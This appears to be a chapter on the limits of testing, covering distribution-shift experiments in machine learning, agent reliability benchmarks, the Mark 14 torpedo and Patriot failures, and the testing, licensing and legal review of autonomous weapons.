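### Failures that tests of one unit cannot show

The calculations so far give the average failure rate of one system, which leaves out how failures combine when many copies run at once. Suppose a hospital runs 100 robots with the same software, and each has a 1% chance of failing each day. On average, one robot fails per day. If the failures are independent, ten or more robots will fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years. But if the cause is a fire alarm that shuts every glass door in the building, all 100 could fail together three or four times a year. Testing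 one robot would not distinguish these cases, because its failure rate is 1% in both.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. Identical copies of a program are an extreme case because they share every fault. Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

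Testing many copies at once may not reveal the problem. A hundred robots working for 30 days produce 3,000 robot-days, and if the robots fail independently, a clean record puts the daily failure rate below 0.1%. But if the main danger affects all the robots on the same day, the record contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

Simultaneous failures can also do more harm than the same number spread over a year. For example, a hundred robots stuck at once could block the corridors during a fire. If stuck robots call a human operator for help, the operator will always be free in a test with one robot, so the test won't show what happens when many call at once. Driverless taxis face the same risk, as a blackout in San Francisco showed in December 2025.

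Adversaries break the link between testing and use in a different way, because they choose the situations. A vandal who has noticed that the robot has trouble with glass can close a door in front of it on every trip. Its collision rate is then 50%, although closed doors made up only 0.1% of the tests. Against someone who can bring about any situation, the relevant figure is the highest θ in the list, not the average. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, showing that this figure is below 0.1% would take 3,000 clean tests of every situation.

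Even that would cover only the situations on the list, and adversaries look for ones that aren't on it. They may also tamper with the system. Hodge and colleagues include cyber-attacks among the reasons an autonomous system's behaviour changes during its lifetime. After a successful attack, the failure rates measured in testing may no longer apply.

A system can also change its surroundings without anyone intending it. Nurses tired of robots wandering into their wards might start keeping the glass doors closed. The robots would then meet more closed doors, and a survey of the hospital before they arrived would have missed the change. In such cases P depends partly on the system, so nobody can sample it fully before deployment.

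A small trial may also miss the effect. Suppose a navigation app sends 50 drivers down an empty side street and saves each of them five minutes. The trial correctly measures the benefit to 50 drivers, but sending 5,000 down the same street would create a traffic jam. The company could expand in stages and collect evidence at 100 drivers, then 200, then 400, but it could rely on each result at the next stage only by assuming that the street doesn't fill up in between.

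## What machine-learning experiments found about performance on new data

Bounds on error under shift describe the worst effect a change in conditions could have, and researchers have also measured the effects of particular changes. They usually start with a held-out test, which scores the trained model on part of the dataset that engineers set aside before training. They then score the same model on data from another source.

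Many of the early experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. For almost a decade, researchers had competed to raise their models' scores on its test images.

### A test set rebuilt from the same recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether models would keep their scores on new images collected in the same way as the originals. They took photographs uploaded around the same time to Flickr, the original source, and paid crowdworkers to select correctly labelled ones under the original instructions. The new test set had 10,000 images. They also built a 2,000-image set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of smaller images.

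Every model scored lower on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, and one of the best models went from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10 the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points. But the models finished in nearly the same order as before, and a straight line described the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The old scores were wrong by more than ten points as predictions of performance on new data, but they were still a good way to choose between models.

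Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point either way. Researchers had also spent years adjusting their models to do well on the same test images, but if overfitting to that test had caused the drop, the latest models should have lost the most, and they tended to lose slightly less than older ones. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy. A detail of how people had cleaned the data therefore changed accuracy by about ten points, even though the experiment was designed to keep conditions the same.

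### Odd angles, bad weather and new hospitals

ImageNet photographs mostly show objects in typical positions and surroundings. In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately varied these conditions in *ObjectNet*. They tested models on 50,000 photographs that crowdworkers had taken in their own homes, with the background, object rotation and camera angle chosen at random. On the 113 kinds of object that the two collections share, performance dropped by 40 to 45%. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between their scores on the two collections remained large.

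Part of that gap came from the design of the test. In the reanalysis *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that the models could name only a single object, though many photographs showed cluttered scenes. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that isolating the object substantially reduced the gap. The original figure is relevant to a household robot, which would also encounter clutter, but it doesn't measure the effect of unusual angles alone.

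*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. The paper compared AlexNet, a model from 2012, with later models. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean held-out images but only 23% fewer on average across the corruptions, so about half of the improvement carried over to degraded images. The reduction in errors ranged from 43% for changes in brightness to 11% for the blur of frosted glass.

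Few companies deploy a classifier on photographs with artificial snow. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, therefore assembled ten datasets with changes taken from real applications. Five of them show the range:

| Task | What changed | Score in the comparison setting | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides | A hospital absent from the training data | 93.2% | 70.3% |
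| Detecting toxic comments | The worst-scoring demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, in the worst-scoring region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Fields in North America instead of Europe | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Completing computer code | Software projects absent from the training data | 75.4% | 67.9% |

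A low score on new data may only mean that the new task is harder for any model. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, so the heads are harder to tell apart. Koh and colleagues checked for this where they could by training a second model partly on data from the new conditions and testing both models in those conditions. The second model scored 63.3% on the wheat photographs, which shows that the task was feasible and that much of the gap came from the change in conditions.

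WILDS doesn't show how often a change in conditions lowers performance, because its makers picked datasets with large drops. They left out others where they found no appreciable drop, including one on recognising objects filmed from cars in different places and one on judging the sentiment of reviews written at different times.

They also tried three training methods designed to cope with such changes. One raised the worst group's score on toxic comments from 56% to 70%, but on most of the other datasets the methods were no better than ordinary training, and some were much worse. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had also found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialised methods on seven image datasets. A later benchmark study, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), attributes most of the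 earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

### Models that pass the same test and differ elsewhere

The experiments so far compare different models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compared models that engineers would regard as interchangeable.

Engineers choose a network's design, training data and settings, but its starting values are random numbers that the computer generates from a "seed". Training adjusts these values until the model does well. Many different final sets of values score about the same on held-out data, and the seed affects which set the training reaches. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many such models.

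Two of these models may rely on different features of an image. If those features nearly always occur together in the held-out data, both models get similar scores, which give an engineer no reason to prefer either model. In other data, the features may occur separately, and one model may then fail where the other succeeds.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the models. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The held-out scores did not reliably indicate which models would do better on the pixelated images.

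A larger model called BiT, first trained on a much bigger collection, reached 52% accuracy on ObjectNet, compared with 26% for ResNet-50. But its copies also differed from one another more under stress than on the held-out test.

The same thing happened with language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 of them to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how closely each model's choices correlated with the share of women in various occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on stereotypes about twice as much as others.

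The researchers also trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the models gave equally well-calibrated probabilities on four familiar types of camera, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that they had not been trained on. This evidence is weaker because only 287 images came from the new camera, although the models' results varied more on those images than chance would readily explain.

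For an assessor, this means a stress-test record applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a company retrains the model with the same recipe and gets the same held-out score, it still has to repeat the stress tests. Those tests can reveal differences between the copies only in conditions that somebody thought to include.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures on new data share one cause, shortcut learning. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

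D'Amour and colleagues describe Winkler and colleagues' finding that a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors often use to mark the skin around suspicious lesions. The ink appeared in both the training photographs and the held-out ones, so relying on it worked on the held-out photographs. But a model meant to help with diagnosis would see lesions that doctors had not yet marked.

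Using this shortcut raised a model's score on the held-out test. A doctor's mark can reflect information that the photograph lacks, such as the patient's history, so a model needed the ink to get the best possible score. Training with another seed would therefore not have removed the problem. In other cases, a model could score equally well with or without the shortcut, and whether it learns the shortcut may depend on the seed.

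To detect a shortcut, engineers need examples in which it gives the wrong answer, such as unmarked cancers, and these are often scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several ways of correcting models that had learned shortcuts. The corrected models consistently did worse on the final test than on the examples used to choose between them. With only two examples of a rare group, a model could get both right by luck and be chosen.

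Knowing which correction to trust is also hard. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one shortcut benchmark could do poorly on another, and concluded that some benchmarks do not measure the methods meaningfully. The researchers advise engineers to use the benchmark most similar to their own problem. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs may not help either, because a strong shortcut can keep a model confident while it is wrong (*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, 2025).

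### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for relying on held-out tests comes from a much larger experiment. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from decades-old statistical methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on old data against its accuracy on new data. In many comparisons, the points fell close to a straight line.

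R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 when every point lies on the line. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models on another rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images from WILDS, where the years and the mix of regions had changed. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line.

The line usually ran below the one that would mean equal accuracy, so the models still lost accuracy in the second setting. But an engineer who has tested several models in both settings can predict a new model's accuracy in the second from its accuracy in the first. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) showed that this can sometimes work without labels from the new setting. Measuring how often two models give the same answer requires no labels, and where accuracy follows a line, the rate of agreement tends to follow a similar one.

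Miller and colleagues' results are compatible with the experiments on seeds because they compared models whose held-out scores differed widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose scores were almost identical. A held-out test can therefore distinguish a good model from a poor one but be useless for choosing between good models with nearly identical scores.

Miller and colleagues also proposed a simple theory of the line. It uses the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations and spreads out values close to 100%. In the theory, each class of input forms a cloud of points, and the change in conditions alters the distance between the clouds and their width:

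probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

Here α is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes, and γ is the factor by which their width changes. If the clouds move 30% closer together and keep their width, a model with 95% accuracy on old data has about 87.5% on new data.

The derivation assumes that the rest of the change is random and unrelated to the models. The relation can fail if an adversary who knows the models picks the change, or if the change alters the shape of the clouds. Adding ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44, but adding noise with the same statistical pattern as the images gave an R² of 0.93.

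### Where the relation weakens or reverses

The tumour-detection task from WILDS is the most worrying exception. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from 95% down to about 50% at the new hospital, and 50% is no better than chance. Miller and colleagues still found large differences after averaging each type of model over ten training runs. They trace the shift in the data mainly to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue.

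Models that score better on held-out data similar to their training data sometimes score worse on data from new conditions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in several datasets. They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best held-out scores will miss it, because they have discarded the models that do best on new data.

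*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one way to produce such a reversal. In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit partly gave away the answer, and some of the training labels were wrong. Among models trained until they fitted even the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on the old data had lower accuracy on the new data. Either stopping training earlier or removing the wrong labels restored the usual relation.

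An average over new data can also hide groups of examples on which models that scored higher on the old data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, and some of the groups they found contained more than half of the new data. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that were among the best at one hospital but the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

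A search for failures will usually find some, so a small group would be weak evidence. These groups are large enough to make luck a less likely explanation, and Salaudeen and colleagues report that the examples in them share recognisable features. However, the researchers needed labels for the new data to find the groups.

Salaudeen also worked on *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which questions the choice of benchmarks. If cows appear on grass in both the old and the new photographs, a model that identifies cows by the grass will do well on both. The paper derives the conditions under which a change in the data exposes such a shortcut, and shows that under those conditions accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks it audited show the line, so they are probably poor tests of reliance on shortcuts. The paper recommends looking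 for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old associations.

This criticism limits what the line can support, but the line is still real. The satellite images came from real places and later years, and the scores on them were predictable. If shortcuts keep working in a new setting, a model that uses them will keep working too. The disagreement is about how often shortcuts fail in deployment, and benchmarks chosen for other reasons can't settle that.

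### Current models and agents

Large models have been trained on so much of the web that it is hard to find conditions that are new to them. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that web-scale training data may already include the image styles that older tests treated as unfamiliar. A high score on such a test may then reflect broad training rather than an ability to cope with novelty. Broad training is useful if it covers the conditions of use, but the score is little evidence of how a model will perform in conditions that the training missed. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

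Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 language models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA had 165 questions that required web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench had 26 airline customer-service tasks, after the researchers excluded 24 with faulty answer keys or ambiguous instructions.

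Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data and tools, and reworded the instructions. For each change, they divided the agent's new accuracy by its original accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent that solved 80 tasks before a change and 72 after it would score 0.9.

Most of the models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more. The drop varied substantially between models, and the newest models were only modestly better. GPT-4o, an older model, reworded the instructions to imitate hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. It was instructed to preserve every detail, but if it omitted one, the agent would have lost marks unfairly.

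These agents therefore handle some technical disturbances well and remain sensitive to wording, a weakness that Sclar and colleagues had found in a much older model. The good results cover only mild, accidental changes on two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks. When given the same task five times with nothing changed, the agents often solved it on some attempts and failed on others, so one successful run is weak evidence even for the tested conditions.

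### Average accuracy and rare failures

When accuracy on new data is predictable, a company can choose the best model and estimate how many errors its staff will have to catch. This predictability helps less when failures must be rare, because a small drop in accuracy can multiply them. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the best model's accuracy fell only 2.9 points, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, which is 2.8 times as high. A much weaker model's accuracy fell 12.5 points, but its error rate was only 1.9 times as high as before.

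The theory from Miller and colleagues leads to the same pattern. With the clouds 30% closer together, as before, it gives these error rates:

| Error rate on old data | Error rate on new data | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |
| 0.01% | 0.46% | 46 times |

In the last row, accuracy falls from 99.99% to 99.54%, making errors 46 times as common. An accuracy of 99.54% would still look excellent on most benchmarks. The lower rows extend a simplified theory far beyond the error rates in these experiments, so they illustrate the danger but don't predict how any real system would behave.

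A dangerous failure may also be too rare to change average accuracy much, like the robot's collisions with glass doors in the first hospital. If a model fails every time in a situation that makes up 0.5% of the new data, it loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy, so it could still lie very close to the line.

Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have a good average. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. But five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 trials. Even with no severe violations in those trials, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their rate at about 2.3% of runs.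 If repeated runs of one task tend to fail together, the bound could be as high as 11.5%.

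## What weapons testing shows about untried conditions

Armed forces can't stage a war to test a weapon the way machine-learning researchers can try a model on new data, so they test in peacetime, usually in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a design meets its specification while they can still change it. In operational testing, typical users try the weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat. Both stages produce effects evidence, but they can only imitate the conditions that matter most.

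Official accounts of two American weapons failures are detailed enough to show what the tests missed. Because both cases are notorious, they show how test results can fail to predict performance in untried conditions, but not how often this happens.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo on American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. Engineers had tested it extensively on the range at Newport, Rhode Island, but in combat it ran too deep, often exploded too early, and often failed to explode when it hit a ship. According to Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, 21 months passed before the Navy had corrected all three faults. The fullest account is *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the weapon.

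The depth fault came partly from the way engineers recovered torpedoes after a test. They replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float. The two heads originally behaved much alike, but the Bureau then raised the explosive charge in stages from 507 to 668 pounds, and the exercise head no longer matched the heavier warhead. The Naval Undersea Museum also attributes the deep running to this difference in weight. No number of test runs with exercise heads could have revealed the effect of that difference.

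The engineers' method of checking the torpedo's depth was also faulty. The depth control measured water pressure at a point on the hull where the pressure did not match the torpedo's true depth. The recorder used to check the depth had the same error, so a torpedo that ran ten feet too deep produced a log showing the intended depth.

Better evidence existed, but the Bureau discounted it. Engineers sometimes fired torpedoes through nets and used the holes to measure their depth. When the results differed from the depth recorders' readings, the engineers trusted the recorders, because nets hang crooked in a current. In 1938, half of one destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned in an exercise off California, and many surfaced with mud on their heads from the seabed 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance. The Bureau did not tell the fleet about the ten-foot depth error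 until August 1942, after new net tests.

The early explosions came from a secret magnetic exploder, which was meant to set off the warhead under a ship's keel by reacting to the way the hull distorts the earth's magnetic field. In May 1926 a torpedo with this exploder sank an old submarine, and the Navy ran no more live tests like it before the war. According to the official history, the first shot succeeded. Matthews and The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* count two shots, one of which failed. Even one success with no failures is almost no evidence of reliability, since at 95% confidence it rules out only failure rates above 95%.

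The Navy ran other tests of the exploder, but mostly at one magnetic latitude. The earth's magnetic field varies in strength and direction around the globe, and submarines carried the weapon to the Pacific and the Southern Hemisphere. Submariners thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated at most 2%. In July 1943, Admiral Nimitz, the Pacific commander, ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch off the magnetic feature.

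That exposed the third fault. On impact, a spring was supposed to drive a firing pin into a detonator, but the pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. A hard, square hit pressed the pin against its guides, and friction slowed or stopped it. Newport's engineers had found this problem in the late 1930s and fixed it with a stronger spring, but they tested that spring at gentler impacts than those in war, and the fix stopped working when torpedoes became faster. Over the same stopping distance, deceleration grows with the square of speed, so it is about 2.1 times as great at the Mark 14's higher setting of 46 knots as at its lower setting of 31.5 knots.

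Design analysis could probably have found much of this. The engineers knew the weights of both heads, and navigators had charted variations in the earth's field for more than two centuries. The Bureau later issued a formula for using the exploder that accounted for magnetic latitude and target size. The force on the firing pin could be calculated from mechanics. Matthews, drawing on a television documentary, reports that Albert Einstein, while a consultant to the Bureau, concluded that the pin was deforming on impact. The pressure error at the depth control was harder to find this way, because it depended on how water flowed around the hull and nobody suspected it. Measuring the depth with an independent instrument would have been a more dependable way to find it.

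Combat was slow to reveal the faults because they hid one another. The magnetic exploder was unlikely to go off early when torpedoes ran far beneath a ship, and the contact exploder was fully tested only when crews stopped using the magnetic one. A premature explosion could also look like a hit through a periscope. In mid-1943 a report from the submarine command at Pearl Harbor listed just nine contact-exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. That July, the crew of the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at one tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes produced explosions.

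After the torpedo's failures, Admiral Blandy, the Bureau's chief, ordered that no torpedo device become standard until the Navy had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle. He also rebuked the Bureau and Newport because apparently nobody had questioned the design even though it hadn't been tested this way. Either realistic testing or questioning the design might have prevented months of failed attacks.

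### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery assigned to protect the area never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

The Army designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. A battery was meant to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in place and ran for days, and their targets flew at about five times the speed of sound.

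The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted that count into seconds, using registers that held only 24 binary digits. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. These losses added up, shifting the range gate, the patch of sky where the radar looked for the missile, in proportion to the computer's running time and the missile's speed.

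| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the missile lay outside the gate, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The tests had not included long continuous runs, and a total of test hours doesn't show how long each run lasted. If testers had switched the system on a thousand times and run it for four hours each time, they would have collected 4,000 hours, forty times as many as the battery at Dhahran had run, but the range gate would never have shifted by more than about 27 metres. Formulas that predict future reliability from total failure-free hours assume a constant failure rate, but the Patriot's chance of failure depended on how long it had been running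 since it was last switched on.

Design analysis could have found the fault with a few lines of arithmetic if somebody had asked how long a battery might run. By 11 February the Army could have calculated the safe running time without looking at the code. Israeli crews had recorded a 20% shift of the gate after eight hours, and Army officials knew that the system would lose a Scud at 50%. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours. Officials corrected the software but did not work out this limit, because they assumed that other crews ran their batteries for shorter periods. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a figure. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

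The Israeli data also show that observing a system in use can reveal a fault. Israeli crews recorded their system's behaviour and found the drift early enough for a repair to be made, though it was delivered too late. American commanders had portable recorders but chose not to connect them because they feared shutting the system down.

### Black boxes and untested scenarios

An engineer could read the formula behind a Patriot's range gate, but many newer weapons depend on machine-learning components whose rules nobody wrote. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, argues that normal testing cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system may have to decide. Commanders therefore need a reason beyond test results to trust the system in situations unlike those tested.

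If testers pick 20 factors, such as wind, fog, terrain and the number of vehicles nearby, and try each at three levels, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, which would take 110 years to test at one per second. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Simulators can run through enormous numbers of them, but then someone has to show that the simulator resembles the battlefield in the ways that affect the weapon.

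Aircraft makers have never tested every combination of speed, height and load. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, an IDA report by Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), explains that they don't have to, because engineers understand aerodynamics well enough to test near the edges of an aircraft's safe range and infer that it is safe in between. The engineers' main uncertainty is about measurement. With a black-box system, testers can't be sure that the factors they varied are the ones that drive its decisions, so they have no sound basis for inferring how it will behave between test points. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but in fact stops for a certain shade of red.

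Porter and colleagues compare a landmine with a robot sentry that shoots enemies who come too close. Both determine whether something nearby is a target. People understand what triggers a pressure mine, so they know without testing it that it can't tell civilians from soldiers. The sentry might rely on weapons, uniforms or the way people walk. If all the soldiers in its tests wore uniforms and all the civilians did not, a perfect score would not show which of these it relied on, and a sentry that relied on uniforms would shoot a uniformed postman.

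This is why testers ask for insight into how a system makes decisions. Porter and colleagues want them to obtain a model of what causes those decisions, then check it by predicting the system's behaviour in new situations. A surprising result is useful even if it does no harm, because it shows that the model is wrong. Testers learn more from each trial this way than by counting failures, since a series of correct predictions supports confidence in the model as well as in the system.

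Porter and colleagues report that manufacturers' claims to proprietary software have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers. They recommend that the Pentagon acquire rights to the decision software and build recorders, which the Patriot lacked, into each system. The Department of Defense recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records what a system perceived and how it chose among actions. Such records can help testers tell a sensor fault from a gap in the training data. But the department concedes that the records may not make AI components understandable and that few resources exist for the method.

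The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states more bluntly that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change their output and their behaviour depends in complex ways on the training data. It recommends complementing physical tests with mathematical proof and involving testers from the start of development. Neither guidebook treats the problem as a reason to stop building such systems.

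### Licences for particular missions

Even if no test programme can show that a system will work in all conditions, an authority can still approve it for those where the evidence is good. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, another IDA report, propose doing this with licences. A driving licence covers certain vehicles and is based on several kinds of evidence, such as a road test, a course and the driver's history. A licence for an autonomous system would likewise specify the missions and environments it covers and how operators may use the system.

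The developer would submit an assurance case for each claim, for example that a drone will not crash into obstacles. The evidence could include test results, proofs about the software, records of use in similar conditions and details of how the developer built the system. The authority would then decide whether the case justified a licence for a given mission.

One example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Wind pushes it off course and makes it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and power lines. A licensing authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground, then for strong winds or obstructed ground but not both, and only later for general use. Evidence that the drone can handle each condition separately doesn't show that it can handle both together.

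Tate and colleagues want tests scored against explicit standards of good and bad behaviour, which can be easier to write than the system itself. For example, it is easy to see that getting stuck is a bad outcome, even though choosing a path through rough ground is hard. Monitors would apply some of these standards during missions. A system that keeps learning would need periodic relicensing, so its testing may never end.

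Some capabilities are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. For these, Porter and colleagues propose training the system like a junior doctor. The armed forces would field its safest functions under supervision and record what it would have decided about the riskier ones. Testers could then study those decisions in real situations without the harm of carrying them out. But if the system would have fired and its supervisor did not, nobody learns how the enemy would have reacted or what the system would have done next.

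Licensing makes the linking assumption explicit, since every licence states where its evidence applies. Licensing was still a proposal in 2016, and Tate and colleagues admitted that they could not say in advance how to carry out every step. They expected the evidence to be difficult but possible to produce. The plan also depends on commanders respecting the limits in wartime, when an unlicensed mission may look better than no mission.

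### Enemies who adapt

An enemy who learns that a weapon works badly in fog will attack in fog or make smoke. Success in the tested conditions also gives the enemy a reason to avoid them, so the better a weapon performs in those conditions, the less often it may meet them. The enemy thus deliberately makes the test conditions less representative of actual use.

The Bureau of Ordnance foresaw that other navies might develop countermeasures to its magnetic exploder, so it kept the device secret. This also kept the device from the crews who might have found its faults. The secrecy may have failed anyway, since the official history mentions inconclusive evidence that Japan knew enough about the exploder to alter its ships' magnetic fields. Testing a weapon in secret makes it harder to spy on, but it also means testing the weapon in fewer of the conditions it will face.

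Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to measure how quickly an adversary can find a new way to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can respond. Suppose an enemy needs 10 weeks to find each weakness and starts looking for the next once the last is repaired. If the owners take 2 weeks to field a repair, the weapon is exposed for 2 weeks in every 12, or 17% of the time. If they take 20 weeks, it is exposed for 20 in every 30, or 67%. Thorough retesting adds to the repair time, so an army may have to choose between fielding a barely tested repair and leaving open a weakness the enemy already knows. The Patriot's correction, for a fault no enemy was exploiting, took 10 days to reach Dhahran after its release.

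A weapon that learns in the field might respond faster. But the Department of Defense notes that tests of such a system show only how it behaves at the time of testing, and that it may forget its training for rare but important situations while it adapts to common ones.

Users also change the conditions a weapon operates in. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to hit buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Human crews could judge whether the new tactic was working, but with an autonomous weapon, the department expects much of that job to fall to testers.

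### Legal reviews and a proposed ban

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A reviewer must know what the weapon will do when used as expected, so the legal conclusion depends on the same linking assumption as the engineering conclusion. Evidence that a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians in a desert may not support a review of its use in a city.

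The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Realistic tests must give confidence that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though some categories are exempt. The directive does not forbid black-box systems. No fixed set of tests can fully meet its requirement concerning adaptive adversaries.

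In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed a stricter rule that would have states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues that a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will strike can't limit the harm to civilians as the law requires. A clean test record would satisfy this rule only if it came with grounds for predicting the weapon's effects where it will be used. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest by target, place, duration and scale of use.

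Opponents of a new ban, including the United States, have argued that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and that rigorous testing and review are the right standard. Some designs should meet that standard. For example, a ship's gun that fires only at objects approaching at missile speed follows a rule that testers can state and check in borderline cases, and a human gunner would be too slow. Porter and colleagues add that armed forces have already fielded many autonomous systems, so critics who only list the difficulties give testers nothing they can use.

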